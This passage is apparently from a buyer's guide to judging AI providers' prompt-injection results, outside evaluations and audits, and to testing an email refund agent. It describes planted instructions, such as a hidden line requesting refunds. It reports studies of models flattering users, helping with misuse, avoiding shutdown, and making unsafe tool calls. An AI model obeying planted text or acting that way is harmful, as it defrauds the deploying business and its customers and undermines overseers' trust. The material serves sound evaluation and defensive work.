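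The limit should be calculated from the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, which would wrongly lower it to 0.23%. The ten attempts on each scenario are not independent, since successes clustered by scenario when the safeguards were absent.

Even the 2.3% limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the buyer cares about. Anthropic chose them, partly to make sure that the model always saw the attack. They may be harder or easier than the web pages a particular company's agent visits, and the calculation can't account for that difference. Anthropic says in its September card for Fable 5.1 that it took its browser attacks from tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had designed them to get past Opus 5 with its safeguards on, so a result of zero is weaker evidence that the model can resist attacks.

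The safeguards also account for more of the low attack success rate than the model does. These safeguards, called auto mode, combine the probes that Anthropic runs in its own products with its action-blocking classifier. Auto mode lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, and for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. The two models' results are nearly the same with auto mode on, and those results don't apply to a buyer who will not have it. The browser results also omit the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, which matters because a filter that blocked every action would also score zero.

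Anthropic could be clearer about whether outside developers can get these protections. The Opus 5 card describes auto mode as available in all Anthropic products that use its Chrome connectors, and by September it was also the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A company whose staff use those products gets the protection. The retailer's agent is not one of those products, because it calls the API from the retailer's own code. Anthropic says it runs the probes in "many of our products" but does not list them, and the chapter on prompt injection does not mention API customers. The retailer should ask whether its API traffic passes through the probes and get the answer in writing. Until then, it should use the column without safeguards. It can build its own filter for incoming emails and its own check on refunds, but Anthropic's figures would not apply to them.

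### The same model, measured again

Opus 5 looked weaker against attacks in September than it had in July, although the model's name had not changed. In the coding test with thinking on, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 0.56% and 13. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

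In July the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. By September it had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, so the July and September figures come from different tests. A buyer comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5.1 should take both figures from the September card, which gives 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, rather than use July's 2.0% for Opus 5.

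The coding rise is harder to explain. A stronger attacker is an unlikely cause, because Sonnet 5's results hardly moved, at about 0.3% of attempts and 7 of 40 scenarios in both cards. Fallbacks may be the cause, since Anthropic included them for the first time in September. When a classifier for hacking or biology blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it, and Opus 4.8 had done much worse in July. If about a third of the attempts had gone to Opus 4.8 at its July rate, the average would have been about 2.7%. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, fallbacks to Opus 4.8 did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to attack. If fallbacks did cause the rise, it would matter less to the retailer than to a software company, because emails about late parcels should rarely trigger a classifier for hacking.

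Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier coding runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because an API change had turned it on by default. The mistake affected the Claude 5 models, including Opus 5. The July rates for Opus 5 were 0.56% with thinking and 0.41% without, which suggested that thinking made no useful difference. The corrected rates are 2.68% with thinking and 3.61% without. Turning thinking off therefore makes Opus 5 easier to attack, though the effect is much smaller than the one Anthropic measured on Opus 4.8. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. The retailer could make the same mistake in its own tests if it left the setting at the default.

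How text reaches the model is another part of the configuration. Anthropic's tests place the malicious instruction in tool results, the material an agent fetches while working. A developer might instead copy each customer's email into the user's message. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those for Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model had become less resistant to malicious text that users paste in. Anthropic also covers pasted text in its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*. If the retailer's software copies emails into the user's message, Anthropic's good results on its tool-result tests may not apply to it.

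### Comparing providers

On the July benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic concluded that an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. It also observed that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Comparing one attempt with 15 would normally break the rule of conceptual coherence, but the mismatch here favours Sol, so the conclusion holds for this test.

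The test conditions were not equal, however. Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards but reached rival models through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, the comparison understates how far the Claude models themselves lead. The comparison can also overstate Claude's lead when attackers have practised on a rival model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warned in July that Gemini's result was not directly comparable. In September, Anthropic stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in this way.

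Defenders may also benefit from practice. Gray Swan shares the attacks on each participating company's models with that company, which helps it fix weaknesses. A later good score on similar material might reflect that practice as well as general resistance. The July benchmark used new scenarios, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Anthropic also chooses the benchmarks for its own system card. It used to report another Gray Swan test, Agent Red Teaming, but retired it because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum. That is sensible, because a test that every new model passes can't be used to compare them, but it means buyers can no longer follow one measure from older models to new ones.

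The size of Claude's lead changed quickly. In July the best rival's rate was about eight times that of Opus 5. In September the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, less than twice Opus 5's 4.8%, although most other rivals were between 24% and 53%. Claude's ranking was steadier, with Claude models coming first in the competition, in the replay of its attacks and on both versions of the benchmark. The retailer can treat this ranking as evidence that recent Claude models resist planted instructions better than the rivals tested, but the results don't justify writing "ten times safer" in a purchasing document.

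Even that order may not hold for a particular kind of agent. The September card reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts at rates of 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The email agent reads messages and issues refunds by calling tools, so the tool-use figure is the closest to its work. In the competition, however, tool use was the weakest setting overall, with attacks succeeding in 4.82% of attempts, against 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. A ranking that mixes the three settings could mislead a buyer who needs only one.

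OpenAI and Google give buyers less to compare. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra gives no rate for prompt injection, and the unauthorised transactions reported in its full card arose from confusing situations, not deliberate attacks. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, separated prompt-injection results by setting. Another VentureBeat article described an outside test in which the company Promptfoo tried to talk GPT-5.2 into breaking its own rules. Promptfoo's success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it used conversations of several turns. OpenAI's card had no equivalent figures.

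Gray Swan's results provide some of the missing data on Google's models. When Gray Swan replayed the competition's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But these results, like the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, are for models older than Gemini 4, and a buyer cannot assume that Gemini 4 performs the same way.

Publishing more results can make a provider look worse. Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser made a headline, while a provider that publishes no figure gives journalists nothing to quote. The retailer should not treat a missing rate as a low one. Anthropic publishes how often planted instructions succeed against a tool-using agent, per attempt and per scenario, after a stated number of attempts and without safeguards that API customers do not receive. The retailer can ask OpenAI and Google for the same result.

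## Judging outside tests and audits

Outside test results can add to the provider's own figures because an outsider usually has less reason to want a good score. How much they add depends on the arrangement. The outsider may be a government institute that chose its own tests, or a contractor that spent two days on tasks the provider set.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, contribute independent methods and add expertise. A buyer mostly wants confirmation, which outside help doesn't always provide. For example, a virologist who helps a provider write better test questions improves the test but doesn't confirm the result.

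### What to ask

The buyer should first find out who ran the test, because providers often run tests that outsiders wrote. Irregular wrote a hacking test in the Opus 5 card, but Anthropic ran nine of the test's challenges itself. Another test in the card, ExploitGym, came from university researchers working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model being tested judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended software flaw. Anthropic disclosed this, and the model judged only attacks that had already captured a secret code. Even so, neither the Irregular result nor the ExploitGym result is an outside evaluation.

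If outsiders did run the test, six questions decide how much weight it deserves.

A provider that chooses the tests can leave out an area where its model is weak, even without meaning to. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should set their own measures, not just check those the company picked.

*Which version did they test?* Outsiders often get an early snapshot, since the final model may be ready only days before release.

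Some outside evaluators get no time with a model before release and others get more than 20 working days, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A rushed tester can miss a dangerous ability, or mistakenly report one that a second run would have ruled out.

*What access did the evaluators have?* The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels, each pairing a type of access with an amount of information. The first is black-box access with minimal information. The second is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities. The third is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation's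 result.

*Who paid?* A tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle.

*Who controlled publication?* Brundage and colleagues point out that providers usually grant special access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Providers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, so the evaluations in a system card may be a favourable selection of those that took place.

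### Three outside evaluations of Opus 5

The Opus 5 card answers some of these questions and leaves others open.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute, hacking | Gray Swan, prompt injection benchmark | Contracted testers, cybersecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests? | The institute | Gray Swan, with the UK and US government institutes and model developers | Anthropic set the tasks; the testers chose the attacks |
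| Which version? | Early snapshots | The final snapshot, without added safeguards | An earlier snapshot, with safeguards |
| How long? | Days not stated; up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt | Rates given for up to 15 attempts | About 100 hours for Trajectory Labs, 16 for 10a Labs |
| What access? | Pre-release access; use of safeguards not stated | Inputs and outputs | Attacks on the protected model; further access not stated |
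| Who paid? | Not stated; the UK government funds the institute | Not stated; Gray Swan is also an Anthropic contractor | Anthropic |
| Who published? | Anthropic, in the institute's own words | Anthropic | Anthropic, in its own words |

The institute's work is the most independent of the three, and its findings differ in emphasis from Anthropic's executive summary, which states that Opus 5's hacking abilities "fall short of Mythos 5". Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 on the institute's tests, which simulate attacks on a company's computer network. It completed one of these attacks in eight of ten attempts. In a second, better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

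Both statements can be true. Anthropic's tests mostly measured how well a model finds software flaws and turns them into working attacks. In one test, Opus 5 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 52.4% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. The institute measured how far a model could get through a network with known kinds of weakness, starting from inside it. It also warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against an alert security team. A buyer who read only the executive summary would miss the institute's judgement that the two models are similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the findings verbatim, because a paraphrase might have hidden the difference.

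Gray Swan's case is more mixed. Its staff and others published a full paper on the competition behind the benchmark, so a buyer can look up details that Anthropic leaves out. But Anthropic does not say whether the newer benchmark still counts only attacks that the agent conceals, as most of the competition did, so the retailer should ask. Anthropic's comparison with GPT 5.6 Sol also omits the paper's warning about absolute rates.

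Gray Swan is owned independently of Anthropic, but the two do business together. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's automated attack tool and lists the company among its contracted testers. This relationship does not show that Gray Swan's results are biased, and the company would lose customers among other developers if they caught it favouring one of them. But a buyer should not treat its figures as being as independent as a regulator's.

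The contracted testers tried to get Opus 5 to help with harmful hacking tasks despite its safeguards. Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using prompts written for that task. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task. Anthropic does not expect the successful method to carry over easily to other tasks, but this is its own interpretation of its contractor's work. A criminal group could spend months on an attack, so 10a Labs' lack of success in 16 hours shows little more than that the safeguards are not trivially weak.

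In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported on a live bug bounty, in which outsiders could attack its latest model. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out, and Anthropic promised to add the results later. The retailer should check for an updated card, because those outsiders would be attacking Opus 5 itself.

A provider can also help readers by reporting any doubts that outside testers have about their own results, as OpenAI did with Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra. If the card had mentioned only Apollo's name and the low rates of misbehaviour, it would have given a much better impression of the model.

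Government testers have no product to sell, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This raises a question about future American results but gives no reason to doubt the UK institute's findings on Opus 5.

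### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company accessed the other's public models through the API and switched off some outer safeguards on its own models for the tests.

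Anthropic looked mainly for misaligned behaviour, such as flattering users, helping with misuse or acting to avoid being shut down. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the system prompt well when a user's message conflicted with it. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. In a test of factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more false answers. The retailer would have to choose between an agent that passes too many questions to staff and one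 that sometimes gives customers a false returns policy.

The exercise does well on several of the six questions. The testers chose the tests and published their own findings. A company also has little reason to flatter a competitor, so Anthropic's finding that a rival's models matched or beat its own is more persuasive.

The exercise had limits, though. Each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew much better how to get good results from them, so differences in scores may partly reflect how each company ran the tests. Both had a commercial interest in the outcome, and neither had access to the other's weights or training records. They could also have ended the arrangement if the findings became embarrassing. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are no use for choosing a model in December 2026. The exercise does show that rivals can test each other's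 models without exposing important secrets.

### A Claude model as reviewer

Anthropic also had another Claude model review the alignment chapter of the Opus 5 card. The review, on page 80, identifies two shortfalls in the assessment. A buyer should read them before relying on the chapter.

A model's review of a draft is useful in the way a careful colleague's comments are. The model can read a long draft quickly, compare its claims with the evidence and point out conclusions that go too far. It can do this before publication, when staff can still run another test or change the wording. Publishing the criticisms also exposes Anthropic to questions it could have avoided.

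A review by Claude is still Anthropic reviewing its own work. The company trained the reviewer, decided what material it would see, wrote its instructions and controlled whether its comments appeared. If Claude models share a blind spot, the reviewer may miss a problem that the tested model has and the automated graders overlooked. The reviewer also cannot insist on seeing a missing record or refuse to sign. The provider controls the answers to all six questions, so the retailer should count the review as evidence of a careful internal process, not as an outside test.

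### Reporting standards as a checklist

Several groups have written standards for what evaluators and providers should report. A buyer can use these to find gaps in a report, even without the expertise to judge the science.

STREAM, a standard that researchers published in August 2025, lists what a system card should report about tests of chemical and biological risk. The card should describe the threat that a test is meant to represent, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to draw out its full ability. It should also compare the results with human performance and explain how they led to the conclusion, including what result would have changed it. These items are easy to apply to refunds too, though the subject is very different. If a provider cannot state what prompt injection success rate would have delayed a release, the test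 may have had little influence on the decision.

Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an evaluation more than its results. They list who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what resources and access they had, what protected the process from interference, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Most of the six questions fit under these headings, so an audit card is the best place for the retailer to start.

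The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues quote its "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, which include independence, transparency and enough technical access to assess the characteristic in question. They observe that AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access each evaluation needs. A buyer who asks whether an evaluation met AEF-1 therefore also needs to ask what access the testers had.

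Governments are also working on common evaluation practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, since a test may imitate a typical user, an expert or an attacker. The retailer needs results for an attacker who can only send emails, but few published tests imitate one.

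None of these standards guarantees a sound test, because an evaluator could fill in every heading and still have used easy scenarios. But an empty heading gives the retailer something specific to ask. For example, it might write, "Your card names an outside tester for prompt injection. Which snapshot did it test, for how many days, with which safeguards, and could the tester publish without your approval?" A provider can answer this in a few lines without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

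### Four levels of assurance

An audit goes further than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, using secure access to non-public information. An auditor might test the model, interview staff, read the minutes of a release decision and check whether the company followed its own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support.

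| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; can speak mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
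| AAL-3 | Takes fewer things for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, since an AAL-2 audit could find serious faults and a company with no audit could be careful. Most outside assessments fall below AAL-1, the highest level reached in current practice. Brundage and colleagues note that most assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

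The UK institute's hacking tests probably reach AAL-1 at most. The institute tested a pre-release model, but it relied on Anthropic to supply a representative snapshot, and its published findings cover one system's abilities rather than the company's practices. No outside test in a 2026 system card can rule out that a provider withheld an important record, but this is a limit of the available methods, not evidence that any provider did so.

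Staff of Apollo Research, METR and AIUC helped write the paper. All three organizations assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper's low rating of current practice is still credible because it applies to their own work.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Until auditors do this, the retailer can ask which changes since the audit would have led the auditor to test again.

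### Cost, confidentiality and who pays

Outside evaluations take up a provider's staff time and can interfere with release dates. Charnock and colleagues reply that common standards would shorten negotiations and that a single liaison could coordinate the work, as in other industries. Evaluators also have limited time and computing power. The French government's AI institute recommends that those with limited resources first work out which results matter to a decision, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. These burdens on providers are a weak objection to evaluating the largest ones, since one good evaluation can serve thousands of customers who would otherwise each try to repeat it. The objection is stronger for small developers, who might be unable to afford a full audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, suggests matching the demands to the risk.

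Providers have better grounds to worry about confidentiality. An evaluator could leak information or accidentally carry knowledge between the companies it works for. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. The Canadian institute similarly supports disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details. This approach works well for tests involving biological weapons, and it leaves providers little excuse to withhold an ordinary prompt injection rate, which Anthropic publishes without apparent harm.

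The hardest objection is that if the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable opinion. They also propose a mandatory waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that has government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but the company would still choose and pay its auditor.

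Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes instead that the companies pay into a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to start it. An auditor would then depend less on any one company. But the Forum is the companies' own organisation, so auditors might still avoid findings that would embarrass the whole industry unless someone else controlled the fund. Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest for decades, and their reports are still useful because auditors can lose their licences. AI auditors do not yet face a comparable penalty.

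### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

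The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no settled standards to audit against. The companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by January 31.

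Desai says the accord does not define who counts as a qualified auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits, and so has an interest in stricter rules that would favour established firms. The criticism is still sound. A second auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

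Buyers probably won't see the auditors' findings. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and neither the four layers nor the published deadlines require the company to give customers a report or a summary. A company could choose to publish one, and large customers may be able to negotiate access under a confidentiality agreement. The retailer can ask its provider for the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the date of the evidence and any summary the board allows it to share.

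Even a full report might contain little about the email agent. The controls in the accord cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could find that all these controls work well without ever testing whether a line of white text in a customer's email can trigger five refunds.

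## Repeating the tests on your own application

Anthropic tested how Opus 5 handles requests about disordered eating. Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless replies to 96.89% of the requests that posed a risk when used through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.67% on claude.ai. Failures were about nine-tenths lower on claude.ai with the same model, at 0.33% compared with 3.11%. The claude.ai system prompt probably explains most of the difference, since it asks for concise replies and points people to a helpline. The settings also differed a little, because claude.ai always uses extended thinking.

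Neither result applies directly to a company that sells diet products and uses the model through the API. The company writes its own system prompt, so its failure rate could be near either figure or higher than both. It can add protections comparable to Anthropic's, as the card advises, but it has to test whether they work itself.

In a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole deployment, by which they mean one model version together with its tools, permissions, settings and operating environment. They say a good result from the vendor can reduce the work but cannot replace a test of the deployment.

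### How prompts, tools and further training change the results

A few sentences in a system prompt can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and education, then asked for data the models were not supposed to retrieve. They ran each model with three system prompts that differed only at the end. The first had no addition, the second told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the third encouraged it to call tools first and use all of them.

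GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden tool call in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with the safety wording and 16% when urged to use its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steadier, at 80%, 95% and 74%. Both models are about a year old, and their successors' rates can't be inferred from these. But a retailer might well tell its agent to look up the customer's record before every reply, without suspecting that the instruction could affect safety. The effect is also hard to predict. DeepSeek V3.2 became safer when urged to use tools, rising from 21% to 50%, mainly because it unexpectedly made fewer tool calls.

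Attaching tools also matters, because a model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts and tested five open-weight models on them. Each request appeared once as plain chat and twice with tools available. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. Safety wording in the system prompt cut that share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so part of the gap may come from the wording. However, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using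 Tools Agentically* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that read images, which is relevant if customers send photographs of damaged goods.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can do more damage than either. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight open-weight models, all fine-tuned using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after light training on general instructions or coding examples. Training on school mathematics problems left its refusals intact.

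Repeating the same training with a different random starting point typically changed compliance by 5 points, and by as much as 26. A vendor that retrains its model on the same data therefore needs to test it again. Even training meant to improve refusals can reduce them. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a model refused 59.0% of one set of unsafe prompts before it was fine-tuned to refuse in a more psychologically informed way, and only 17.0% afterward. These experiments used fairly small models, and larger commercial ones may be less affected. A retailer buying a finished email agent should still ask whether the vendor fine-tuned the model, because the provider's system card would not describe the fine-tuned version.

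### From harms to scenarios

The retailer should begin with the harms it would have to pay for or explain, rather than a list of AI risks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, covers five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It suggests identifying how people will use the application, checking which risks apply to each use, and then judging how serious each would be. For the email agent, this process might produce the following scenarios.

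| Harm | Test email | Sign of failure | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund triggered by a planted instruction | A late-parcel complaint with a hidden line requesting five refunds | A refund in the test payment system | A customer asks for refunds on five recalled items |
| Refund outside the rules | A customer argues over several emails about an order delivered 45 days ago | A refund in the test payment system | The order arrived 29 days ago |
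| Disclosure of another customer's data | The sender asks for the address on someone else's order | The address in the reply | The sender asks for the address on their own order |
| Wrong account of the returns policy | A question about an opened item | A reply that contradicts the policy | None; a needless handover to staff is the opposite error |
| Missed emergency | A report that a product has injured a child | No handover to staff | "This delivery is killing me" |

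The last column is there because an agent could pass every other test by refusing everything. The counterpart "please ignore my previous email" deserves particular care, because honest customers do write this and it looks a lot like a planted instruction.

The retailer's own mail is the best source of test messages. The retailer can draw a random sample from its 50,000 monthly messages, replace names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones, and keep the spelling mistakes, long threads and mixed languages. Attacks will be rare or absent in the sample, so staff have to write some and insert them into otherwise ordinary messages. Hsu and colleagues also recommend scenarios with conflicting instructions, outdated data and failing tools. For example, if the payment system times out after accepting a refund, the agent might try again and pay twice.

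The retailer should set aside some scenarios before developers start improving the agent. If they rewrite the system prompt until it passes a test, they have fitted the prompt to that test, so only unused scenarios can show how the agent handles new mail. Hsu and colleagues also advise setting minimum acceptable results before the first run, and not letting a good average make up for missing one of them. It is much easier to decide that one undeserved refund in 300 attacks is too many when no launch date depends on the decision.

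### The bare model first, then the whole application

The retailer should first test the model with no system prompt, filters or other additions, using a test whose questions and result the provider has published. This checks the retailer's own testing setup. The bias test in the Opus 5 card is a good choice because Anthropic ran it without a system prompt and with thinking off. Opus 5 correctly answered 81.6% of the questions whose text contained the answer.

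If the retailer draws 1,000 of those questions at random, chance alone could move its result by about 2.4 points in either direction, or somewhat more because many of the questions come from the same templates. A result of 80% would therefore be reassuring. If the result is 65%, the most likely explanations are ordinary ones, such as a wrong setting, a different model version or a faulty grading script. The retailer should rule these out before suspecting the provider.

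Next, the retailer runs its own scenarios on the full application, with the real system prompt, email filter, refund rules and tools. The tools should have the same names, descriptions and permissions as the live ones but connect to a copy of the payment system that contains only invented customers. Leaving the tools out to save time is a common mistake, because an agent that declines a fraudulent refund in conversation might still issue one when it has the tools to do so.

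IMDA recommends testing the complete application first and then its parts, for example by removing one component at a time. If planted instructions fail with the email filter on but often succeed with it off, the application relies mainly on the filter to stop them. The retailer then knows that an outage or a careless change to the filter would let many of these attacks through.

The test should record both the refunds the agent tried to issue and those the refund rules let through. Cartagena and Teixeira found that software blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but they saw no sign that it made models attempt fewer such calls. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls did block the requests. A retailer whose agent reasons this way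 needs to make sure its refund limits are in the payment software as well as in the prompt.

If employees approve large refunds, they are part of the application too. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a wrong proposal, which the system will block even if they approve it, to see whether they notice. They also suggest recording how quickly reviewers decide and how often they reject proposals. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds adds little protection.

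### How many trials

The retailer can also use the calculation that gave an upper limit for the 129 browser scenarios to plan a test. To show at 95% confidence that planted instructions succeed less than 1% of the time, it needs 299 independent trials in which none succeed, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

Comparing two versions of the application takes far more. Suppose one system prompt has a true failure rate of 2% and another 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (its significance level), the number of trials for each version is approximately

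n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 2% and 4%, this comes to about 1,140.

| Aim | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Support a rate under 1%, with no failures | 299 |
| Support a rate under 1%, with one failure | 473 |
| Support a rate under 0.1%, with no failures | 2,995 |
| Support a rate under 0.01%, with no failures | About 30,000 |
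| Tell 5% from 10% | About 430 per version |
| Tell 2% from 4% | About 1,140 per version |
| Tell 0.2% from 0.4% | About 11,700 per version |

These are minimum numbers of trials, and a good agent can still miss the target. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A retailer that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. It must not keep adding trials until the result looks good.

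IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, which is a sensible first aim, but 50 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. IMDA also states in a footnote that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but the usual formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is about 63%.

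All the numbers in the table assume independent trials. Repeated runs of one email are no more independent than the repeated browser attacks on one scenario were, and ten emails that differ only in the customer's name are only a little better. A standard correction is

effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Thirty scenarios run ten times each make 300 trials, which looks like enough to support a rate under 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 55 independent trials, and a clean result supports a rate under roughly 5%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is nearly 10%. For the comparison of 2% with 4%, ten runs per scenario at a ρ of 0.5 would raise the requirement from 1,140 trials per version to about 6,300.

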